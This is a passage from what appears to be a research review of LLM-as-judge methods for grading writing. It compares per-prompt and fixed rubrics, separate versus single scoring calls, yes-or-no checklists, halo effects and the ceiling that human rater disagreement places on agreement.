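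Much of comparative judgement's reliability may come from the number of times each essay is read rather than from the absence of a rubric. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* lists as the method's biggest advantage that many examiners judge each student's work. A school could also average twenty rubric scores for each essay, so a fair test would give every method the same number of readings. Comparative judgement is also the least informative of these methods for a student, because a place in a ranking doesn't show what to revise.

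## Fixed rubrics or new criteria for each prompt

Under the EssayBench method, a judge answers the same questions about every argumentative essay, whatever the assignment. For the Main Street essay, it would consider whether the evidence is sufficient, but not whether the writer thought about delivery vans or shops on the next street. Some researchers therefore have a language model write new criteria for each assignment. Others take a rubric that people have agreed on, decide once how to interpret it, and apply that interpretation to every text.

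### Five new criteria for every request

In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) favor new criteria for each prompt. Their benchmark has 1,239 requests in 100 subject areas, including white papers, tender proposals and continuations of novels. Many requests come with source material or call for a particular style, format or length. Wu and colleagues argue that no fixed list can cover all these demands. For example, a general question about accuracy doesn't require the judge to check a report against the financial statements that came with the request.

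A language model first writes five criteria for the request, each with a name, a description and an explanation of what the scores mean. A judge then scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion and gives a reason. The overall score is the average of the five.

Suppose the request is for an essay about monkeys in a simple tone for children. One criterion might be "suitable for children". Its description would mention word choice and sentence length. A text that a child could read alone might score 9 or 10, and one full of unexplained terms might score 1 or 2. An essay that scores 4 on this criterion and 8 on the other four averages 7.2.

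Wu and colleagues had five annotators compare two responses to each of 300 requests and pick the better one or declare a tie. The table shows how often two judges agreed with the annotators.

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all writing | 69% | 65% |
| Written by experts for each domain | 40% | 59% |
| Written by a model for each request | 79% | 87% |

With 300 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the advantage of new criteria is probably real. The poor result for the experts' domain criteria casts doubt on fitting questions to a genre. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the variety of requests within each domain. A domain such as finance and business is also much broader than a genre such as the narrative essay, so the result may not apply to genres.

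The annotators judged the responses by the requirements in the request, so criteria that repeat those requirements had an advantage. Some of the gain may therefore come from checking whether a text followed instructions. This check matters less for a school assignment that only sets a topic.

Wu and colleagues also used the scores to select the top half of 24,000 training examples. Two small models trained on that half each scored 8.49 on the benchmark, barely more than the 8.45 and 8.46 they reached with all the examples. Without a comparison with a random half, these results are weak evidence that the criteria identify better writing.

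### Splitting broad criteria and removing bad ones

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, start from the problem that a model's first list of criteria is often too broad. For the request "Write me an essay about monkeys", one of the first criteria was whether the essay includes at least one factual detail about monkeys. Almost any essay would pass, so the criterion can't separate a good essay from a mediocre one. Their procedure refines the list in five steps:

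1. A language model reads the request and eight sample responses, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first list of yes-or-no criteria.
2. The model checks each criterion against the samples. If more than two samples pass, it writes two narrower criteria. The one about factual details could lead to one about the role of monkeys in spreading seeds and another about the diversity of monkey species, both of which are in the final list.
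3. Filters remove any new criterion that largely repeats or contradicts another. They also remove criteria that favour responses by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those by GPT-4o.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula gives less weight to criteria whose answers tend to go together.

Shen and colleagues justify the longer list with an upper limit on how often the combined answers favour the worse of two responses. In the simplest case, there are $m$ equally weighted criteria. Each favours the better response by an average margin $\mu$, its error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Then

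$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]}\right)$$

Going from 7 criteria to 20 makes the exponent almost three times as large if the errors are independent, but only 19% larger if their correlation is 0.3. The formula also assumes that every criterion favours the better response on average, which is why the third step matters.

The weights in the fifth step are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the answers and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a third is independent of both, and all three have the same variance. The first two get 59% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weights. Since they measure almost the same thing, 50% would be fairer. The formula therefore reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

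Shen and colleagues tested the lists on two sets of paired responses. The first has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The second, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each judge picked the right response.

| Criteria | Human preferences, GPT-4o | Human preferences, Llama 3.1 405B | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B |
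|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 66.9 | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| From the request alone | 55.2 | 56.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| From the request and samples | 64.7 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Refined, equal weights | 71.2 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Refined, weights from the formula | 73.7 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 64.8 |

The largest gain, 17.7 points, is for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, which isn't a test of writing. On human preferences, judges using the refined lists scored 6.6 and 4.0 points higher than a judge without criteria.

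The judge matched human preferences less often with an unrefined list than with no list, and lists written from the request alone lowered accuracy by at least ten points. WritingBench criteria also come from the request alone, yet they did well in that study. One difference is that the WritingBench judge gives scores from 1 to 10, while this one answers yes or no. With only about seven yes-or-no answers, two responses will often get the same total. Accuracy as low as 42% on a choice between two responses suggests that ties counted as errors. If so, a list of twenty criteria has an advantage simply because it produces fewer ties.

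The JudgeBench result also depended on which model wrote the sample responses. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. When a question has a correct answer, GPT-4o may include part of the solution in the criteria it writes after reading a stronger model's responses.

### What the refined lists reward

For the monkey essay, the refinement turned 7 criteria into 33. The first list covered structure, focus and tone. The final list has nothing on structure or focus, but it has criteria for monkeys in folklore, monkeys in scientific research, the illegal wildlife trade and parallels with "existential themes". The filter for repetition missed some clear cases, since two criteria concern how monkeys support biodiversity through their interactions with other species and two others concern their influence on art, music and dance. A disorganized essay that touched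 on every topic could score higher than a well-made essay on how howler monkeys communicate, which would fail most of the criteria.

Another request was for the shortest possible sales email from someone who speeds up shopping websites. The first list of criteria included a 100-word limit and a criterion against technical jargon. The final list had 30 criteria. It still included brevity but not the word limit, and it gave credit for case studies, statistics, a metaphor, the steps of the service and technical methods such as caching, which could not all fit in a very short email.

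These two lists are only examples, and the refined criteria predicted human preferences better overall. But the lists show a risk in splitting criteria until few responses pass, because a feature that is rare in a handful of samples doesn't necessarily make a response good.

### Locking an official rubric

Supporters of fixed rubrics worry more about consistency. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* that a judge given an ordinary rubric reinterprets it for every text, so its standards can shift with small changes in the prompt. In their method, RULERS, a model interprets the rubric once, and the judge then applies that interpretation to every text.

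For the persuasive essays in ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o converts the official six-level rubric into four traits and 20 checklist items. A program stores the checklist with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. One item is whether the essay uses relevant evidence from the source text, which the judge scores 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

The judge must also copy a supporting quotation and give its sentence number, and a program checks that the words are there. For broader items, such as the order of the reasons, the judge can cite a whole paragraph. In the printed example, a sixth-grader urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who took aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave the evidence item a 2, quoting a line about becoming more aware of other countries' needs, but gave only a 1 for explaining how the evidence supports the position.

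Each trait score depends on the share of possible points the essay earns. If the five items under a trait get 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the essay earns 60% of the points, which becomes a 4 on the scale from 1 to 6. A regression fitted to 200 human-graded essays then predicts the human grade from the trait scores, and a second adjustment gives the predictions the same distribution as the human grades.

Checking that quotations appear in the essay catches invented evidence, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant. Rubric items about omissions are harder to verify, because a grader can't quote a sentence to show that an essay never answers an objection.

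Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with the judge's holistic rating, both before and after the same kind of statistical adjustment. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Texts | Holistic rating | Holistic rating, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by English learners (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
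| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The statistical adjustment accounts for about a third of the improvement on the two essay collections and more than half on the other two. The rest may not all come from the checklist. In the printed example, the regression for RULERS also uses essay length, while the adjustment of the holistic rating uses only the rating. Project Essay Grade included word count among its features, so length may explain some of the gain on student essays. A fairer comparison would include length in both regressions.

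Hong and colleagues also had the judge reinterpret the original rubric each time instead of using a fixed checklist, while keeping the other steps. Kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on persuasive essays, from 0.53 to 0.51 on the learners' essays, and by about 0.06 on the other two collections, but each difference is within the margin of error. A fixed checklist also preserves any mistakes made in writing it. When GPT-4o converted the ASAP rubric three times, one of the checklists contained an item with no basis in the official rubric.

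### When the judge has an official answer

With RULERS, the choice of judge model made almost no difference on persuasive essays. Kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.72 across four models, compared with 0.20 to 0.48 for their holistic ratings. The choice still mattered on summaries, where kappa with RULERS ranged from 0.21 to 0.45.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, makes a broader claim and tests it with newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores.

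However, Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. To separate its effect from that of the criteria and score levels, Lin had the judges regrade twelve of the questions with less guidance. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the judges. Removing the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer barely changed the correlation, from 0.88 to 0.89. Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.63 and raised scores by 7% of full marks.

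A story or an opinion essay has no answer key. Some of Lin's questions asked for essays, and the six writers' average essay marks differed by at most 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a rubric with 26 levels or no guidance. Judges can easily agree when they give every essay nearly the same mark. No people graded the essays, so, as Lin acknowledges, the six writers may have been equally good or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. The experiment therefore supports using cheap judges for questions with official answers, but not for grading prose.

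*Autorubric* (2026) reports a less favourable result for open-ended work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked research reports against yes-or-no criteria that experts had written for each question. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the decisions (kappa 0.53), but they disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about depth or listing items. Grading stories and opinion essays depends heavily on these harder judgements, so a fixed list of criteria is unlikely to make judges interchangeable for such writing.

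### Model-written and human-written criteria

People can write criteria for each prompt too, but it takes a long time. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *ResearchRubrics* that 101 research requests and their 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request. One person drafted the request and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues did not use model-written drafts, because reviewers may stay too close to the draft.

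How well a model can replace this work depends on how specific the criteria need to be. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had five models write criteria for whole types of task, such as summarising news or replying in a conversation. On every task, at least 80% of the distinct criteria GPT-4o wrote without sample texts matched human ones. Most models were less consistent, but broad qualities such as coherence and relevance are evidently easy to name.

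Criteria for a single question are harder for a model to write. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared criteria written by Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, with those physicians had written for the same health questions. About 56% of each set had no close match in the other. Some of the model's unmatched criteria may be sensible points that the physicians left out, but many were generic. For a question about a woman in labour at a rural clinic without a surgeon, the model's criteria covered urgency and transfer to a hospital. The physicians' criteria also covered what to do about heavy bleeding or a prolapsed umbilical cord while waiting.

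In this example, five of the model's ten criteria wrongly deduct points for good behaviour. One deducts five points from an answer that does not suggest managing complications at home without professional care. Such mistakes may help explain why the same physician-written answers averaged −0.04 under the model's criteria and 0.37 under the physicians', where 1 means all the available points. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43.

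Both figures improved when the model was first given physicians' criteria for similar questions. The average rose to 0.41 and the correlation to 0.55, but the list became more repetitive. A school could likewise give the model criteria that its teachers wrote for earlier assignments.

Dhole and Agichtein also tested whether the criteria helped a judge choose the better of two answers. Physicians' criteria for the particular question worked better than general criteria, and a model's criteria worked better when the model had seen similar examples. But the worse answers in this test came from a model following criteria for unrelated questions. A judge with specific criteria can easily spot an answer that addresses the wrong things, so the result shows little about choosing between two relevant answers.

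Sharma and colleagues found that having a model elaborate on criteria written by experts can also lower a judge's agreement with human graders. The elaborations may add demands that the experts never intended.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Criteria written for a single prompt fit the task better, but they make scores harder to compare. A student who gets an 8 in September and a 7 in March under different lists may have improved but faced a harder list. In the study by Dhole and Agichtein, a change of criteria lowered the average score of the physicians' answers by 0.4, though the answers were unchanged. Under a fixed rubric, a 4 has the same description in both months, although one assignment may still be harder than the other.

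The problem is much smaller when everyone writes for the same prompt. A teacher could have a model draft criteria for the Main Street assignment, then correct and lock them before grading the first essay, so that all thirty students are graded against the same list. In a benchmark where every model answers every request, a strict list lowers all the models' averages, though it can still favour a model that is good at what the list covers.

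A school should be more careful about criteria that depend on the essays. The refinement procedure replaces a criterion when more than two of eight samples pass it. If the samples came from a class that had just learned to answer objections, the procedure could replace the criterion about answering objections because nearly every essay met it. That would be reasonable in a contest, where the judge only has to find the best essay, but the teacher would lose the evidence that the lesson had worked.

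## Whether splitting the judgement raises agreement

Most of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. EssayBench's sub-questions did better than a five-trait prompt with two of three judges, and RAND's tree of criteria did worse than a single rubric with all five judges, but it isn't clear which difference was responsible in either case. A designer who moves from one rating to many answers usually makes four changes at once, and each could raise or lower agreement on its own.

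### Four changes and how to test them

Suppose a judge gives the Main Street essay one score from 1 to 6 for evidence. The table shows four ways to change that design.

| Change | In the Main Street example | What a fair test keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adding criteria | The judge also considers whether the writer thought about delivery vans | The number of calls and the form of the answers |
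| Splitting a criterion | "Evidence" becomes one question about the example and another about how it supports the claim | The ground that the questions cover, the number of calls and the form of the answers |
| Separate calls | Each question goes to the judge in its own message, along with the essay | The wording and number of the questions |
| Yes or no instead of a scale | "How good is the evidence?" becomes "Is the evidence sufficient?" | The content and number of the questions |

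Every test should also use the same judge, essays, human grades and rule for combining the answers.

The effect of switching to yes-or-no answers is the hardest to isolate. A yes-or-no answer carries less information than a score from 1 to 6, so designers who drop the scale almost always add questions to compensate.

If the researcher looks only at the total, separate calls make it hard to tell whether splitting the rubric helped, because averaging the replies from nine calls makes a score steadier whatever the questions are. A strict test would compare the score from nine separate questions with the average score from nine replies to the whole rubric.

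### The halo effect

The main reason to expect separate calls to help is the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of a text influences the score for every trait. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may overrate its grammar. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920 in people's ratings of one another.

A language model can also produce a halo through its own reply, because each piece of text it writes depends on everything before it. If the judge has just written a 2 for content, that 2 can influence the score for organisation. Separate calls remove the earlier score, but if the essay itself creates a strong general impression, as *Inside the Scorer* suggests happens in small models, that impression can still affect every score.

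Less halo should make a combined score more accurate, because halo raises $\rho$, the correlation between errors in the earlier formula for the error of an average. With four traits, lowering $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the average's typical error from 79% to 66% of a single answer's.

Halo is difficult to measure because writers who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so trait scores correlate even when a grader has no halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore uses a statistical model of the scores and looks for halo in what the model leaves unexplained. On two sets of American school essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 on the first and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, and no judge had more halo than the worse human rater on either set. The measure is sensitive to the method of analysis,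 though, as a separate analysis of the human scores put the raters on the first set at only 0.00 to 0.07.

If human raters' overall impressions of a text influence their trait scores (the halo effect), a model judge without that bias could agree with them less. Scoring each trait in a separate call could then lower agreement even though it makes the trait scores more accurate.

An easier remedy is to warn the judge against giving every trait the same score. One of Hong and colleagues' prompts forbids this unless the judge can explain why each score is not one level higher or lower. The risk is that the judge will invent differences between traits when an essay is equally good on all of them.

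### One call or several

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, by Huynh and colleagues, comes closest to a matched test on essays. It used three assignments from ASAP, a large collection of American school essays. One asked for an argument and the other two for a response to a source text. Human raters had scored four or five traits for each assignment. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored the same traits, either all in one call or each in a separate call. In both cases the final score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, so neither arrangement had the advantage of finer scores.

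The table shows Kendall's tau between the model scores and the human trait scores, averaged over the 13 combinations of assignment and trait. The last column shows the results when the prompt also included background on the assignment and three graded example essays.

| Judge | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

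With Llama, separate calls were significantly better on 11 of the 13 combinations and never significantly worse. With GPT-4o, they were significantly better on six and worse on four, and the average hardly changed. Context and examples helped GPT-4o far more than separate calls did, but didn't help Llama on average.

If halo spreads through the scores the judge has already written, scoring the traits in one call should not lower agreement on the first trait, which the judge scores before any other. The results roughly fit this prediction. With separate calls, agreement on the first trait rose by 0.01 for Llama and fell by 0.02 for GPT-4o, while agreement on the later traits rose by an average of 0.03 for Llama and 0.01 for GPT-4o.

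Huynh and colleagues also found that, in the single calls, agreement on the two assignments with source texts fell from the first trait to the third and then recovered. They suggest that this may come from the order of the traits or from the difficulty of judging language, the third trait. The same dip appears with separate calls, so difficulty is the more likely explanation.

In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) tested models on longer and more advanced writing, using 141 literature reviews by graduate students who spoke English as a second language. The reviews averaged about 1,300 words, and two or three experts had scored nearly all of them on nine criteria using a ten-point scale. None of this material had been public, so the models could not have seen it in training.

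GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B scored the reviews in three ways: answering all nine questions in one reply, one question at a time in a continuing conversation, or each question in a separate prompt. The continuing conversation is a useful middle case because the model answers one question at a time but still has its earlier answers in context.

The models tended to agree most with the experts when the criteria were scored in unrelated prompts, especially compared with scoring them all in a single reply, but the effect was small. Each model gave similar scores in all three arrangements, and Wang and colleagues averaged these scores when they analysed the criteria separately. The experts nearly always agreed more with each other than with a model. For the use of connectors, the models' scores consistently differed from the experts' by more than one point. Using unrelated prompts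 is unlikely to close such a gap if the model and the experts understand the criterion differently.

The judges in both studies date from 2024. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three newer models in September 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It used samples from nine sets of human judgements, including ELLIPSE, the collection of essays by English learners. The models received either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, and gave a verdict on every criterion either way.

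The study's main question was whether "decision models", which return probabilities instead of written answers, can replace LLM judges at a lower cost. The answer was the same with sub-questions as with a single rating. A large difference between the two methods would probably have changed that answer, but a small one, like Llama's gain on school essays, might not have.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call did not bring these newer judges close to human raters on the learner essays. Luna gave exactly the human score in 14% of cases, DeepSeek in 15% and Gemini in 30%, while an individual rater matched the other raters in 51%. Rounding accounts for some of the gap. Almost half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded those up, which lowers the measured agreement of a harsh judge.

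Both decision models received the whole rubric in one request. On the same essays, Jev matched the human score in 13% to 15% of cases, depending on the form of the question, and Perplexity's Decider matched it in 47% to 51%. The choice of model mattered much more on these essays than whether the model received the criteria together.

### Yes-or-no answers

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for yes-or-no questions. It replaces the scale for each quality, such as coherence, with a checklist, which for summaries had about 25 questions per quality. The score is the share of yes answers. The paper compares this method with G-Eval, a widely used prompt that asks for one score per quality. Both were tested on news summaries and replies in conversations, which were much shorter than most essays.

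Averaged over 12 judges, Spearman's rho with human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 on conversations. Judges that agreed poorly with human raters when using the scale gained most. On summaries, Mistral Small rose from 0.18 to 0.45 and GPT-4o from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Measured by Kendall's tau, GPT-4 Turbo did not gain.

The checklists also had more questions and smaller ones, so the gain can't be credited to the yes-or-no format alone. Separate calls don't explain the gain, because Lee and colleagues put many questions in each prompt. In a pilot, asking the questions one at a time had made no noticeable difference.

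Huynh and colleagues found a very large difference in a similar test. They used 250 responses to general instructions, with yes-or-no questions about whether each response met particular requirements. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judge and three experts who graded the responses in the same way.

| Judge | One rating from 1 to 5 | Yes or no, separate calls | Yes or no, one call |
|---|---|---|---|
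| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

When all the questions were in one call, the judges' answers leaned heavily towards yes. Lee and colleagues saw nothing similar. It is unclear why, but they grouped related questions and used different texts. Anyone who puts a long checklist in one prompt should check the share of yes answers against a few human-graded texts.

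The single rating did better than the yes-or-no answers for both judges. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the share of yes answers may be a poor score because it counts a minor requirement as much as a major one.

Yes-or-no questions have a clearer effect on how far judges agree with one another. In CheckEval, Krippendorff's alpha among the 12 judges rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on summaries. In *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), three judges ranked 16 chatbots on conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. With a rating from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave only seven chatbots the same rank. With yes-or-no questions, the number rose to 14, then to all 16 after filters removed about a third of the questions. The filters relied partly on the same judges' verdicts on the same chatbots, which may have helped produce the perfect agreement. Judges that agree perfectly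 with one another can still disagree with human readers.

None of these experiments tests the effect of the yes-or-no format by itself on essays or stories, and Lee and colleagues warn that the format may suit long texts poorly. An essay can start coherently and become incoherent halfway through. A yes-or-no answer on coherence then reflects only one half of the essay, while a score of 3 out of 6 can reflect both.

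### More questions and smaller questions

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the effect of adding criteria. Eight judges evaluated responses with and without a checklist that GPT-4o had written for the request. When given the checklist, each judge answered it and then reached its own verdict without using a formula.

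Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist when choosing the better of two responses. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using the checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent. Using it selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose between two responses, but in none of the 48 when they scored a single response from 1 to 5. The scoring test could have missed a modest gain because it used only 250 responses, on which the human raters agreed weakly. Both tests covered general requests to chatbots, not essays.

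The most careful comparison of splitting by itself concerns answers to factual questions, not writing. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), judges decided whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or did not support an answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The "atomic" judge split the answer into single claims and checked each one, while the holistic judge applied a short rubric to the whole answer. Both designs used one call and instructions of similar length. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

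The better design depended on the dataset. Where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the answer into claims was 0.5 to 3 percentage points more accurate, although the difference was significant for only two judges. Where the faulty answers were correct but incomplete, the holistic rubric was more accurate with every judge, by 7 to 16 points on one dataset and 2 to 7 on another. A list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out, and the atomic prompt, unlike the holistic rubric, didn't mention completeness.

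Zhang then had three of the judges split the reference instead and check whether the answer covered each piece. On the dataset with the largest gap, this method was 13 to 21 points more accurate than the holistic rubric. However, the correct labels in that dataset came from a strict rule about completeness. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard, splitting the answer did better than the holistic rubric for every judge.

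An essay grader could make the same mistake. Questions about the claims in the Main Street essay would cover the bakery, the children's safety and the parking, but they would not reveal that the writer never gives a reason in answer to the objection about parking. To find that omission, the designer has to base the questions on what a good argument needs instead.

### When the prompt matches the human grade

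Many comparisons favour one design because only one of the prompts gives the judge the same task as the human graders. In RAND's test on the PERSUADE essays, that was the single-rubric prompt. A judge could have answered every question in RAND's tree correctly and still disagreed with the experts, who had graded with a different rubric.

Human graders also disagree when they grade in different ways. One group of raters gave the essays that Huynh and colleagues used overall grades, and another group gave them trait scores. To compare the two, Huynh and colleagues counted an essay as better on the traits only if it scored at least as high as the other essay on every trait and higher on at least one. Tau between the two sets of grades was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68 on the three assignments.

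On the second assignment, GPT-4o with the holistic rubric reached an agreement of 0.70 with the overall grades. A judge that copied the human trait scores exactly would have reached only 0.66. The strict rule for comparing traits probably lowers the human figures, and the two rubrics didn't cover quite the same qualities. On the argumentative assignment, the trait raters scored conventions such as spelling, which raters using the holistic rubric had to ignore. Still, a result like RAND's could arise even if the judge's trait scores were very good.

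*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed more closely with human tutors when it scored each criterion separately than when it gave a single rating. Two English tutors graded 96 short argumentative essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. In the split design, GPT-4.1 scored each criterion in a separate call, using the tutors' rubric with its description of every level, and a formula with fixed weights combined the scores into a total. In the other design, a single prompt named the four criteria and contained instructions to rate them "mentally" and give one score from 0 to 100.

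Quadratic weighted kappa with the tutors' total was 0.88 for the split design and 0.76 for the single score. The single-score prompt had neither the level descriptions nor the weights. The split prompt also made the model explain why it chose one level and rejected the others. The result supports the split design as a whole, including its use of the tutors' own rubric, but it doesn't show that separate calls were responsible for the higher agreement.

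It does show that good totals can come from mediocre trait scores, which Kucia and colleagues did not test. Kappa for the four criteria ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, well below the 0.88 for the total. That 0.88 may be hard to repeat, however. Bai and colleagues used the same split method on 640 learner essays that other raters had graded, and got a kappa of 0.68 for the total.

A fairer test would have the same people grade each essay twice, some weeks apart, once with sub-questions and once with a single rating, and then compare both model designs with both sets of grades. If each design agreed better only with the grades that matched its format, neither would be the better way to judge writing. A school whose official grades are single ratings may not mind, because it wants to reproduce those grades and should use a prompt that matches them.

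### Which changes have support

Judging each criterion in a separate call has the best support for essays, but the gain in agreement is small. It appears with Llama 3.1 70B on school essays and with three judges from 2024 on graduate literature reviews, while GPT-4o gained almost nothing on school essays. For yes-or-no questions, separate calls can prevent a run of automatic yes answers. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judging one criterion at a time raised the cost by much less than it raised the number of requests. A teacher who wants feedback on each trait has good reason to use separate calls.

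Checklists of yes-or-no questions help weaker judges with short texts such as summaries, but it isn't known how much of the improvement comes from the format. Scales are the safer choice for essays and stories until someone tests both formats with the same questions. There is some evidence that adding criteria helps when the judge chooses between two responses, and much less when it scores one. EssayBench's results suggest that extra criteria can also help with essays if they suit the genre, at least for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The evidence is weakest for splitting a criterion without covering anything new, because no study here isolates the effect of doing so on writing.

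The gains may be smaller with the judges of late 2026, since models that reason before they answer may already consider each trait in turn. Of the studies covered here, only Rao and Callison-Burch tested such recent models. Based on their figures for the learner essays, a designer should probably find a judge whose scores are close to the human ones before deciding how to divide the questions.

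## What agreement with human raters shows

Every result so far uses human grades as the standard, but human raters disagree with one another. A judge can have a kappa of 0.6 because it grades badly or because the human grades are unreliable. Agreement can also look better than it is, for example when researchers compare averages over many texts or when raters see the judge's score before giving their own.

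### The limit set by human disagreement

A standard model in testing treats each human grade as the sum of an essay's true quality and a random error. True quality here means the average grade that a very large group of similar raters would give. The reliability of a grade is the share of its variance that comes from true quality. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses this model to work out how well a perfect judge could do. Write $T$ for true quality and $Y$ for the human grade. If a judge returns $T$ for every essay, its correlation with the human grades is

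$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_Y^2}} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the human grades have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only 0.8 with them. Quadratic weighted kappa has about the same limit if the judge's scores have the same mean and spread as the human grades.

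Averaging the grades of more raters raises the limit. If one rater's grades have a reliability of 0.5, the limit is 0.71 for that rater, 0.82 for the average of two such raters and 0.94 for the average of eight.

The table gives Uto's estimates of kappa for two collections of essays, averaged over the eight assignments in ASAP and the six traits in ELLIPSE.

| Comparison | ASAP, overall scores | ELLIPSE, trait scores |
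|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A new rater with the average of two | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| A perfect judge with the average of two | 0.93 | 0.82 |

A judge can agree with the average of human raters' grades more closely than two raters agree with each other, because averaging removes some of the error in each rater's grade. Agreement between two raters, which researchers often treat as the most a judge could achieve, is therefore too low a limit, as the first row shows. A model trained on human-graded ELLIPSE essays reached about 0.69, better than a new rater would do but well below the highest agreement possible.

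These estimates make some earlier results look better. With the short prompt, the correlation between Llama 3.1 70B's scores and the human trait scores on ELLIPSE averaged about 0.51. A new human rater would reach roughly 0.58, so the model was not far behind a single person, although it graded more harshly.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters overrate long essays, it counts their shared preference as part of true quality. The limit is then too high for a judge that ignores length, while a judge with the same preference can nearly reach it. The estimate can also be imprecise. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers in many occupations and estimates the reliability of the workers' average ratings at only 0.09. That gives a limit of about 0.30, though the assumptions behind that figure may not hold.

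A second round of human grading checks the limit more directly. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a version of the limit for ratings that are noisier for some items than for others, and shows that the square of that limit estimates the correlation between two rounds of rating. If two rounds correlate at 0.64, the limit is again 0.8.

### Averages over many texts

In the earlier example of three models and six stories, the judge's errors cancelled within each model's average. A simple calculation shows how much this can raise a correlation. Suppose that quality varies between systems with a variance of 1, that all texts by one system are equally good, and that the human scores are exact. The judge adds random noise with a variance of 4. If researchers average its scores over $n$ texts per system, the correlation with the human scores is

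$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4/n}}$$

This gives 0.45 for single texts, 0.85 for ten texts per system, and 0.98 for a hundred. Tree-of-Writing's correlation of 0.93 is also a system-level figure.

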